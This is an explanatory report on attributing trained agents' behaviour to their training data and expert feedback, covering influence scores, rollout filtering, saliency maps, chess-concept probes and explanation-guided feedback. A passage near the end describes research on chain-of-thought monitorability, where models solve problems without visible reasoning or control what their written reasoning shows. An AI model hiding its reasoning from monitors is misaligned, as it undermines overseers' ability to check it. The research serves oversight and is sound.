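In a motorway simulation, the researchers tracked which training records most influenced an agent as it learned to slow down when close behind another car. At first, these were any records in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic. Later, they came mostly from situations in which the agent was close behind another vehicle. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero, and the top records showed no clear pattern because the ranking was mostly noise.

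The answer to "which experience taught the car to slow down?" therefore depends on which round the investigator examines. An investigator would learn more from the rounds in which the probability of slowing down rose most than from the final round, which produced the finished agent but came after the behaviour had formed. Finding those rounds requires saved copies of the policy and its data from throughout training.

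The scores were accurate enough to improve training. When the researchers discarded some of the records with negative scores in each round, agents needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. Discarding a similar share at random led to worse performance than ordinary training. Discarding every record with a negative score was often worse than discarding only some of them, probably because the combined effect of several records isn't the sum of their individual effects.

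### Following a record into later rounds

A record that looks harmful in its own round can turn out to help. In a simulation of a lunar landing, Liu and colleagues found experiences that steadied the lander and improved its later behaviour but had negative scores when the researchers considered only the current round. Their method, RL-IF, follows the effect of removing a record through subsequent rounds:

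1. Removing a record z from an update shifts the parameters by Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(θ, z), where b is the number of records in the update.
2. Every later update changes this shift. If H is the curvature of the loss, summed over the records in that update, the shift is multiplied by A = I − (η/b)H, where I is the identity matrix.
3. From the next round on, the altered policy also collects different data. This adds BΔ₀ at each update, where Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the round and B describes how a change in the policy alters the data and therefore the update.
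4. At the end, multiplying the final shift by the slope of f gives the estimated effect of removing the record.

The main recursion is therefore

Δ(after the update) = A Δ(before the update) + B Δ₀

Suppose there is only one parameter, A is 0.9, B is 0.02, and removing a record has shifted the parameter by 0.1 at the start of a new round. After one update the shift is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.092, and after two it is 0.9 × 0.092 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0848. Without B, the shift after two updates would be 0.081. The calculation estimates the interventional effect if it includes B and the replay effect if it leaves B out. A program can calculate the scores of all the records in one pass by working backwards through a stored training run.

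### How well the estimates match retraining

Liu and colleagues tested these estimates on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They trained each robot for two rounds and removed random groups of 4,096 records. They then retrained 32 times without each group, letting the altered robots collect new data, and compared the average result with the sum of the removed records' scores. For the game FrozenLake, they removed single records instead. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

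| Method | Ant, groups | HalfCheetah, groups | FrozenLake, single records |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF without changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RL-IF with changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The group figures are rank correlations and the FrozenLake figures are ordinary correlations, so they can be compared only within a column. On the robots, RL-IF was clearly better than TracIn but still weak. If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 means that comparing the estimates for two groups correctly predicts which removal raises f more in about 57 percent of cases, against 50 percent for guessing. Retraining results vary by chance even when averaged over 32 runs, so a perfect estimate would also score below 1.

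Each removed group probably contained about half the data from the two rounds, since one round produces 4,096 records with the settings the paper lists for these robots. Liu and colleagues removed groups because removing one record typically changed the robots' behaviour so little that random variation hid the effect. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the top-ranked record had a large effect on its own.

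A weak estimate can still help filter data in bulk, because the discarded records need only be worse on average than the rest, and errors about individual records partly cancel out. In the researchers' filtering method, an agent trains for up to five rounds, a program discards the lowest-scoring records, and the agent trains again from the same starting point on the remaining records. Across six tasks, this reduced the amount of new experience needed to match ordinary PPO by more than 40 percent on average. On two of the tasks, it took longer overall because of the extra training and calculation.

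Naming the cause of one decision is much harder. A claim that a particular near miss taught the car to brake depends on that record's score being right, with no other records to average out the error. With correlations of about 0.2, an investigator could use the scores to choose candidates, but would have to retrain the agent without each one before making the claim.

### When do changes in later data matter?

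On both robots, allowing for changes in later data made almost no difference to RL-IF's accuracy. This result need not conflict with Rege's proofs that replay can miss or reverse a judgement's effect, because the general proof doesn't cover a simulated robot, whose surroundings respond only to its actions. RL-IF relies on this restriction because it calculates B from the policy's action probabilities.

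Step size and horizon probably explain much of the remaining difference. The robots were trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty for changing the policy, and the test covered only two rounds. Rege's example of a reversal requires a learning rate above 1. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of agent, but under both analyses the gap should be small when each update changes the policy very little.

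In FrozenLake, the learning rate was 0.005, or 50 times as high, and the agent had no penalty for changing its policy. Including the changes in later data raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69, but the 0.46 has a standard error of 0.16, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Liu and colleagues suggest a rough diagnostic ratio, which is the learning rate times the sensitivity of the collected data to the policy, divided by the curvature of the loss. This ratio was about 500 times as high for FrozenLake as for HalfCheetah, and about 18,000 times as high as for Ant.

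The researchers also prove a limit on how much changes in later data can matter after H rounds. Relative to an upper limit on the effect of later updates alone, the gap is at most

e^α H^α − 1

where α grows with the learning rate and with the sensitivity of the collected data to the policy. If α is 0.05, the limit is 14 percent after five rounds and 32 percent after 100. If α is 0.5, it is already 269 percent after five rounds, which guarantees nothing useful.

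The theorem assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the record. With a constant learning rate, Rege's limit grows with the square of the remaining rounds. The reassuring result for long training runs therefore depends partly on an assumption that many of them don't meet.

The equal correlations on the robots also don't prove that the effect of changed data was small. Both versions of RL-IF left most of the variation between groups unexplained, and some of it could come from changes in data that B didn't capture. RL-IF also assumes that removing a record has a small, smooth effect, so it isn't designed for an agent that switches options after a single bad score. Liu and colleagues say that the effect of changed data may not always be small, and they leave open when it becomes dominant.

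An investigator's safest course is to test a few important records by retraining with new data. If the results are close to those from replay, replay may be good enough for similar records in the same training run. A rare record that introduced the agent to a new option is worth testing separately, because testing a random sample of ordinary records would probably not reveal its effect.

### Choosing which responses a language model learns from

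In language models, the training experiences are usually whole responses, called *rollouts*, that the model writes during reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each used their own method to train a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. Filtering out low-scoring rollouts made training about four times as fast for Hu and colleagues and more than three times as fast for Liu and colleagues.

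*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies a related method to reasoning problems. The method scores each rollout by comparing its gradient with the average gradient of a set of worked solutions that represent the reasoning people prefer. It discards rollouts with negative scores and gives more weight to those with high scores. Across five models and three measures of accuracy, it significantly outperformed the alternatives in 36 of 45 settings. The smallest model answered 46 percent of school maths problems correctly with this method, compared with 40 percent with ordinary PPO.

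Some discarded rollouts had the right answer but poor reasoning. Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and found that correct answers with negative scores contained faulty logic, nonsense or missing steps more often than those with positive scores. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 93. The score can reflect the quality of the reasoning, which a reward for correct answers doesn't measure.

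This method uses the worked solutions, which are expert input, to help choose what the model learns from. A developer could record every rollout's score and show which rollouts the solutions had helped to exclude. But a negative score doesn't identify which solution was responsible, because the program averages all of them. The score may also partly reflect style, since high-scoring rollouts tended to set out their arithmetic step by step. A sound but terse argument might score badly because it doesn't resemble the solutions.

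### Searching for the source of a planted habit

A method that improves training may still be unable to find the rollouts behind a particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested for this ability by planting a behaviour with a known source. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten examples introduced the association, and then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a program gave a bonus to some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT".

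In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The rewarded rollouts were therefore a cause of the behaviour, so a good attribution method should find them.

Among the rollouts that the gradient methods ranked highest, 38 to 42 percent had received the bonus, compared with about 9 percent of all rollouts. But a ranking by gradient size alone, which contained no information about "QZXBT", did about as well, so these percentages don't show that the methods worked.

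This happens because of the training algorithm, GRPO, a relative of PPO. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses all receive 0, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If one receives a bonus of 8, the average is 2, the standard deviation is about 3.5, and the scores are 1.7 for the rewarded response and −0.6 for the others. The bonus therefore makes a step's gradient larger whatever behaviour it rewards, so gradient size can show at which steps the model learned something, but not what it learned.

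The first test also used one gradient for all the rollouts in a step, so it could not have distinguished between them. Nautiyal then calculated a gradient for each rollout and tested whether the methods could tell responses with "QZXBT" from other responses to the same prompt. A simple measure of the probability the model assigned to its own words did at least as well as the gradient methods, because by then the model nearly always produced "QZXBT" and any other answer was unusual. The table shows the AUC after adjusting for this in three training runs with the same settings. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

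| Training run | Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

An investigator with only the second run would conclude that similarity identified the behaviour and gradient size didn't, while one with only the first run would conclude the opposite. When Nautiyal generated a new set of responses from the second run's model, the figure for similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than guessing. The usual confidence interval didn't reflect this instability because it accounted only for variation within one set of responses.

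These results come from one small model and one artificial word, and a simple text search would have found nearly all the rewarded rollouts. Attribution would be most useful for behaviours such as flattery, which have no telltale word, but their true source is also harder to establish. Better records would also have improved the test of individual rollouts. The training log contained codes derived from the responses rather than their text, so Nautiyal had to generate new responses instead of examining the originals.

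Looking at individual words may work better than looking at whole responses, where the gradients of other words can hide the signal. In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" part alone had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 to a reference gradient for the behaviour, where 1 means the same direction. The reference has to come from real responses that contain the word. When Nautiyal instead put "QZXBT" at the start of an invented reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative.

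For most language models, finding the right rollout would still not identify an expert. In Nautiyal's experiment, a program awarded the bonus, so the reason for each reward was known. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, so the investigator would also have to trace its score to preference labels. Either search can go wrong, and if each were right 40 percent of the time, with independent errors, the investigator would find both the right rollout and the right label only 16 percent of the time.

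## What explanations of a trained agent show about its expert input

An investigator who can't trace a decision through the training log can still study the finished agent. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a decision, produced after training by a separate method. Its *fidelity* is how accurately it describes what produced the decision.

The table compares the main kinds of explanation. An explanation can show what the agent responded to (features), which part of its training objective favoured the action (objective), or which inputs it learned the behaviour from (provenance).

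| Explanation | What goes in | What comes out | What it explains | Test of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | An image and the agent's network | A heat map of regions that affect the action | Features | Change the scene and check that the agent responds as claimed |
| Surrogate tree | Many states and the agent's actions in them | A decision tree that imitates the agent | Features | Compare tree and agent in new states |
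| Policy summary | Recorded runs | A few selected clips | None; it describes behaviour | Use the clips to predict what the agent does elsewhere |
| Counterfactual state | A state and an action the agent didn't take | A similar state in which it would take that action | Features | Give the agent the new state |
| Reward decomposition | A reward split into named parts before training | A value for each part | Objective | Check that the parts add up to the values the agent acts on |
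| Concept probe | The network's internal activity and a definition of a concept | How well the activity predicts the concept | Features, if the network uses the concept | Alter the activity and see whether decisions change |
| Stated reasoning | A question to a language model | The model's written reasons | Potentially any of the three | Change the stated reason and see whether the answer changes |

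Only stated reasoning even appears to address provenance. The others can at best suggest where in the training data to look.

### What a bright region means

A common way to make a saliency map is to blur one part of an image and measure how much the network's output changes. Suppose a car's network gives braking a score of 3, and the score falls to 0.5 when the software blurs a van and to 2.9 when it blurs a tree. The van has a saliency of 2.5 and the tree 0.1, so the van appears bright on the map. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel, or read the weights from a part of the network that selects regions of the image.

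*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents, across 11 papers, that were based on saliency maps. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as a claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

The researchers then tested three claims of this kind on agents they had trained, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and edit the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and can gain an advantage by opening a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel was bright on the agent's map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel. But the tunnel became dimmer when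 the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right, so its brightness depended partly on its location. The test did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still have aimed at some tunnels.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency maps often marked the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern, so an investigator could not have told from the maps alone which changes did the most harm.

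The third claim was that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues found no substantial link between an enemy's distance and its saliency, either in recorded play or when they moved the enemies themselves. One of the five enemies did become slightly more salient as it approached in recorded play (the correlation between distance and saliency was −0.28). When the researchers moved that enemy, the estimated effect was about as large but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim, but it can't rule out a small effect for that enemy.

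Later researchers have developed more systematic tests. Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues that scores methods of this type on fidelity, stability and computing time. In another test, a program plays Connect4 while seeing only the cells that an explanation marks as important. If the program wins, those cells contain useful information, but the agent being explained may have used other cells. Comparisons between explanation methods are still uncommon. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, 55 included one.

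Even an accurate map doesn't show whether the agent relies on what it highlights because of expert feedback. An agent trained to drive might have a map that is bright around cyclists after experts drew boxes around them during training, using the kind of feedback in EXPAND. Only training a second agent without the boxes would show whether the boxes caused this.

### Imitating and sampling behaviour

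A surrogate decision tree can describe an agent's behaviour across many situations. The investigator records states and the agent's actions, then fits a tree that predicts the actions. Saulières lists 17 works that use this approach. Unlike a reward tree, the surrogate is not used to train the agent.

High overall agreement can hide serious errors. Suppose a log contains 10,000 decisions, 50 of them near cyclists, and the tree predicts 40 of those 50 wrongly but every other decision correctly. It still agrees with the agent 99.6 percent of the time. Investigators therefore need to test rare and dangerous situations separately. They can also let the tree drive and compare its return with the agent's, because one wrong decision may lead the tree into situations that the log doesn't cover.

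A tree that passes these tests still describes only behaviour. Its branching rules may not match the calculations inside the network. It also cannot show whether a car learned its behaviour from an instructor or from collision penalties.

Policy summaries select recorded situations for a person to watch. One method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects states with a large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. At the junction, braking might be worth 6.2 and accelerating −1, a gap of 7.2. On an empty road, the values might be 5.1 and 5.0. The summary would include the junction but not the empty road.

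This selection depends on the agent's own estimates. If the car wrongly values braking and accelerating equally near a cyclist, the gap is zero and the summary may omit its most dangerous mistake. An investigator should add clips chosen by another rule, such as closeness to a cyclist.

Experts usually compare whole clips of an agent's behaviour, but most explanations cover either a single action or the whole policy. Saulières found 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions, and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. If an expert preferred a clip because the car slowed gradually, an explanation of one press of the brake may not cover that reason.

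### The nearest situation in which the agent would act differently

A counterfactual state is an altered version of a state in which the agent would choose a different action. For example, the car might accelerate at the same junction if the van were 20 metres further away. Some methods make predefined changes to the state, while others train a neural network to generate a realistic image in which the agent takes the other action.

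The investigator must give the new state to the agent to confirm that its action changes, and check that the state makes sense. In Saulières's example from Ms. Pac-Man, the agent moves right, and the methods search for a similar screen on which it would move left. One method generated a screen with no Ms. Pac-Man at all, while a later one generated a screen in which she was partly visible on the left of the maze. The first screen might change the network's output, but a player would learn almost nothing from it about the agent's choice.

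A counterfactual state changes the agent's situation but not its training. If moving the van makes the car accelerate, the van's position affected the decision. To learn whether an instructor's demonstration also affected it, an investigator has to change the training data, as when measuring the replay and interventional effects.

### Connecting an action to a named reward

Reward decomposition gives the most direct account of the training objective. The designer has to set it up before training, so it isn't strictly post-hoc, but people use it to explain trained agents. In the earlier junction example, accelerating scored 9 for progress and −10 for collisions, while braking scored 6.2 for progress and 0 for collisions. Braking therefore lost 2.8 on progress but gained 10 on collisions, an overall advantage of 7.2.

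A list of differences can be long when there are many parts. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If braking also loses 0.5 on comfort, its disadvantages total 3.3. The collision advantage of 10 outweighs them on its own, so the explanation consists of that one part.

If the agent chooses actions by adding up these values, the explanation is faithful even when the agent's predictions are wrong. For example, if the agent estimates a 10 percent chance of a crash when the true chance is 1 percent, it is still correct that the car brakes because of the collision part, but the engineer should investigate the estimate before changing the penalty.

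When the records show who wrote each part of the reward, this explanation can lead an investigator to a particular expert's rule. It doesn't show which experiences taught the agent to expect a collision.

Saulières mentions a method that explains an agent's actions using instructions an expert gave during training. The method, by Fukuchi and colleagues (2017), predicts how an action will change the state after several steps, then selects an instruction that fits the predicted change. The car might explain a turn by repeating the instructor's words, "keep away from the kerb". These words do not establish that the instructor taught the turn, because an agent that had learned the same turn from penalties could receive the same explanation.

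### Chess concepts without human games

An explanation that uses an expert's concepts is not evidence that the expert influenced the agent. For example, AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and was not trained on any human games. Its designers supplied the rules, the learning method and a reward for the result, but no chess player trained it to protect the king or value a queen above a rook.

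McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many familiar chess concepts in its network. They used probes that predict a concept from the network's internal activity. For a concept with a numerical value, the probe calculates

predicted value = w · z + b

where z is the list of activity values in one layer, and w and b are numbers the researchers fit to examples. A penalty keeps most of the weights in w at zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the network. Because the probe is so simple, it has little capacity to work out the concept for itself.

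The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and used a program to calculate each concept's value. Some concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written evaluation rule, and the researchers programmed another 116. For each numerical concept, they fitted probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training.

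Many concepts were hard to predict at first and became much easier after about 32,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, probes could account for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. The resulting piece values approached those that chess players commonly use. Material influenced these predictions early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later.

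Comparisons with an untrained network and with the raw board position showed that training had made the concepts easier to read from the network. A longer 2021 version of the chess paper, however, cites research in which explanations based on input features looked the same for a trained model and an untrained one. An explanation that doesn't change with training can't show what experts contributed to that training.

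A probe may succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies a concept, so its success doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. One Stockfish concept, imbalance, was readable in early layers but had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. Testing use directly is difficult because changing one concept in a position may change another. For example, changing whether a player can capture the queen may also change whether the king is in check. Researchers can alter the network's activity instead, but this may create a pattern that never occurs in play and make the later calculations meaningless.

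A likely reason that AlphaZero's concepts overlap with human ones is that any chess player, human or machine, tends to lose by ignoring the queen's value or the king's safety. Similarly, finding a concept of cyclists in a car's network would reveal little about who, if anyone, had taught it.

### When a match points to an expert

A match is better evidence of expert influence if the agent would be unlikely to learn the behaviour otherwise. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

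P(match | expert taught it) / P(match | expert did not)

Suppose developers train many cars, some with an instructor's demonstrations and some without. If 98 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second slow down for cyclists, the ratio of the two rates is 1.03, so seeing one car slow down is almost no evidence of the instructor's influence. If 60 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second stop exactly two metres before the line, as the instructor does, the ratio is 20, so seeing one car stop there is much stronger evidence.

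The comparison group is important because unusual preferences can also arise by chance. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and examined its reply to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. In two runs, the network gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90 percent, while in the other two it gave a different reply, a6, more than 85 percent. Many players consider the two replies equally good.

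Half of the AlphaZero runs came to favour the Berlin Defence without seeing any human games. Someone who examined only one of those runs might conclude that AlphaZero had learned from the games of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, who was the first to advocate the defence at the highest level. Even if training on Kramnik's games always produced this preference, the preference would be only about twice as likely with that training as without it, based on these few runs.

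### Searching for learned feedback

Developers of language models, by contrast, deliberately train them on human judgements. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) used probes to test whether the models had learned what the feedback rewarded.

In one experiment, researchers trained three small models to write positive film reviews. The reward came from a published list of words rated from −4 to 4, with each rating averaged over ten human annotators. A program added up the ratings of the words in a text, divided the sum by 5 and limited the result to between −10 and 10. The researchers then compared the models' internal activity on phrases such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the differences to train a probe to estimate the reward that each model had associated with a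 word.

The estimates had the right sign for 76 to 82 percent of positive words and 84 to 92 percent of negative ones. One exception was "precious", which humans rated 2.7 but which had an estimate of −0.81 in one model. The estimates were poor at ranking words by strength. Their rank correlations with the human ratings were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, and only the last was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.09 means the probe puts two words in the right order about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

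These errors could come from the language model or the probe. Estimates were less accurate for words that the model rarely wrote, which suggests that it had learned little about them. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear probe may miss detailed ratings even if the model has learned them.

The probes seemed far more successful with models trained on preference labels. They distinguished positively from negatively rewarded text with at least 99.8 percent accuracy, whether training had rewarded helpful, harmless answers or toxic ones. For the toxic models, the researchers swapped the positive and negative examples before training the probe, so a probe that only separated toxic from harmless text would do well in both cases, whatever the feedback had taught the model. Running the same test on each language model before it received any feedback would be a useful control. The paper's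 baseline for the film-review experiment, an untrained probe, doesn't address this problem.

The researchers tested whether some of the internal features they had found affected behaviour. They used GPT-4 to select features that seemed relevant to writing positive reviews, then set those features to zero. Average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, but stayed at 1.43 in the third. The two declines are evidence that the features mattered, though also zeroing an equal number of random features would have made the test more informative.

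Even a perfect probe would recover only the average rating, not the influence of any one of the ten annotators.

### Reasons a language model gives for itself

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, either beforehand or when asked later. The explanation may mention features ("you take warfarin"), an objective ("I try to avoid harm") or provenance ("doctors trained me to give this warning"). Claims about provenance need particular caution because a model's weights don't record which labels produced a habit, so the model can't look this up. It may be guessing or repeating a general description of its training.

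An investigator can test some claims about features. Suppose a model recommends seeing a doctor and gives the user's warfarin prescription as its reason. If the recommendation stays the same after the investigator removes warfarin from the prompt, the prescription was not necessary for it. The investigator can also add a hint to the prompt. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning, the explanation has left out a cause.

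Written reasoning is more likely to be informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make it less informative: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before further training were also better at solving problems without written steps. Reinforcement learning could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on text written by other models.

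The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong contest students about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the students about 6 minutes. This evidence is indirect, because a model that can solve problems silently or hide its reasons may still write down its real reasons. But both abilities make it riskier to assume that a convincing explanation is complete.

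### Finding a fault without finding its source

An engineer can often fix a fault without knowing which expert input caused it. Suppose a saliency map suggests that a car brakes for bridge shadows. The engineer can remove the shadows in a simulator, confirm that the car stops braking, and train it on more scenes with harmless shadows. Finding the original cause might still help prevent similar faults.

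Atrey and colleagues' experiments provide some support for this use of saliency maps. A map highlighted the score display in Amidar, so they altered the score, and the agent then played worse. The map had helped them find a real weakness, since a good player should not depend on the number displayed. They needed the experiment to confirm the weakness and measure its effect on play, which is why they recommend saliency maps for exploring an agent's behaviour rather than explaining it.

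An explanation's errors can also be useful. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The researchers think that AlphaZero's network accounts for part of an upcoming exchange of pieces, whereas Stockfish handles this in its search through future moves.

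Explanations can also help people predict an agent's choices when no expert taught it the relevant idea. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept patterns that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the full version and fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

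Four grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's preferred moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. Before seeing its solutions, they matched its choice in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying the solutions, which showed AlphaZero's continuations but didn't describe any concept in words, they matched it in 24 of 51 new puzzles. All four improved, but there was no comparison group, and the exercise may simply have encouraged them to look for unusual moves.

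An investigator who does need the source can use a tested explanation to narrow the search. If removing a cyclist changes the car's decision and removing the van doesn't, they can start with labels and demonstrations that involve cyclists. Retraining the car without selected groups of labels would take much less computing if the search started with 500 relevant labels instead of 15,000. The search could still miss the cause, because a network can learn to respond to cyclists from feedback about something else, such as smooth braking.

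## Whether explanations help people give better feedback

An explanation may be more useful during training, when an expert can still correct the agent. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that better explanations would help people and agents work together in all four of their phases, for lay users as well as specialists. At the junction, the proposed loop would run as follows:

1. The car brakes late, and the software highlights the van as the thing the car responded to.
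2. An instructor notices that the cyclist isn't highlighted, marks the stop as bad and gives the cyclist as the reason.
3. The software stores the label, the reason and the explanation that the instructor saw.
4. After retraining, the software shows the old and new behaviour side by side, and the instructor decides which policy to keep.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

### Explaining clips before people label them

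Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026), in *Themis*, present open-source software that covers the first two steps. It shows people pairs of short clips, collects their preferences over the web and fits a reward model to them. Before a person labels a pair, the software can generate explanations of the clips and add them to the video. Two of the three built-in methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a network's output. The third is a version of TracIn, a method for finding influential training data.

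The researchers trained agents on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, using a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game reward. These agents generally matched or beat agents trained on the game's own reward, though in Ms. Pac-Man performance sometimes dropped sharply just after the reward model was refitted. The researchers also had up to 1,000 bots log in, watch clips and submit answers. The median response time at peak load stayed below 0.1 seconds.

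These experiments test the software and provide no evidence that explanations improve labels. Chouliaras and colleagues report that turning the explanations on made the experiments take longer but didn't change the results. The explanations could hardly have changed them, because the feedback came from a program that reads the game's reward and doesn't use heat maps. A real test would randomly show people a correct explanation, a wrong one or none, using clips for which the researchers know the right answer.

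Themis also stores less than the loop requires. Its training data consist of the two clips and the preference, and the web platform discards its copy of the feedback after passing it on. The database can hold extra information, so developers could record who gave each label and which explanation that person saw. Both matter for attribution, especially if the explanation reveals the agent's internals.

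### Naming what the robot is unsure about

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that explanations can help. Twelve people compared paths for a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The researchers told them that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and keep away from a laptop and a person. In some conditions, the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, such as distance from the person. In some, it also discarded what earlier demonstrations had suggested about that feature and chose its questions accordingly.

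After ten questions per task, both changes had significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. But they didn't significantly improve people's sense of being able to express what the robot needed to learn, and people didn't significantly prefer the conditions with explanations.

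Part of the improvement may come from how the algorithm interprets the answers. It predicts that a person will choose path A over path B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β w (φ_A − φ_B)))

The sum runs over the features, where φ is a path's value on a feature, w is the feature's weight in the reward, and β is how much attention the algorithm assumes the person gives it. Suppose distance from the person has a weight of 2 and distance from the laptop a weight of 1. Compared with the other path, path A is better by 1 on distance from the person and worse by 3 on distance from the laptop. If β is 1 for both features, the sum is −1 and the predicted chance of choosing A is 27 percent. If the robot has asked about the person, the algorithm sets β for the laptop to 0, and the predicted chance rises to 88 percent.

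This helps if people do what the robot asks. Someone who still weighs both distances and picks B will mislead the robot about the person. One participant said they "liked balancing" the features themselves, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

The results of Merker and colleagues' earlier study with a real robot arm depended on the same assumption about attention. Without it, demonstrations given after an explanation made the learned reward worse by 0.017 instead of improving it. When the researchers applied the assumption to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. People mostly reported emphasising the feature the explanation named, so the explanation probably changed what they attended to, but there is weaker evidence that it made their demonstrations more informative.

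The explanations in both studies always named the right feature. But in simulations for the newer paper, the software sometimes named a feature that people had already taught well, and the robot then discarded what it had learned about that feature and had to relearn it. Even with correct explanations, the learned reward in some simulations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The answers were only about the named feature, so they didn't show how to balance it against the others.

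### A tester who can reject the agent's reward

An agent can also explain the reward it has learned, which lets a person reject a bad one before the agent acts on it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns from ranked recordings of driving. In every recording that includes a dog, a person is walking it. The car could learn to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all. All four rules fit the recordings, but the designers want only the third.

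The method starts with the reward function that is most probable given the rankings. For a chosen situation, the software displays the reward and how much each feature contributed to it, and a tester accepts or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the software shows an explanation from another candidate reward function, and the tester either picks the better of the two or supplies the correct contributions. The software then rules out candidates that conflict with the tester's answers and repeats the process with the most probable one left, until a reward function passes every test. If the car has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, the explanation might give the dog little weight of its own. The tester can spot this in a scene with a pedestrian and a dog, even though no recording shows a dog alone.

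Under idealised conditions, each choice between two explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average. Ruling out a share x of them then takes

log₂(1 / (1 − x))

choices, or about seven for 99 percent. The proof assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which Mahmud and colleagues say may not hold in practice. In their experiments they used 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks. They also prove that one complete correct explanation is enough to determine a linear reward. That is less useful than it sounds, because the explanation in question is the list of the reward's weights, so the tester would in effect be writing the reward function.

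The researchers tested the method in five small simulated domains. Adding ranked recordings eventually stopped helping, because the new recordings contained the same coincidences as the old ones. Feedback on explanations greatly improved predictions in new environments, but the type of explanation mattered. Saliency maps showed that lava was important but not whether the agent should seek or avoid it, since they ignore the sign of each contribution. With four features, up to 16 different linear rewards could produce the same map.

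The paper reports no human participants and assumes that the tester's judgements are correct. In the version for linear rewards, the software treats an accepted explanation as exactly right, so a tester who accepts a plausible but wrong one can permanently rule out the reward they wanted.

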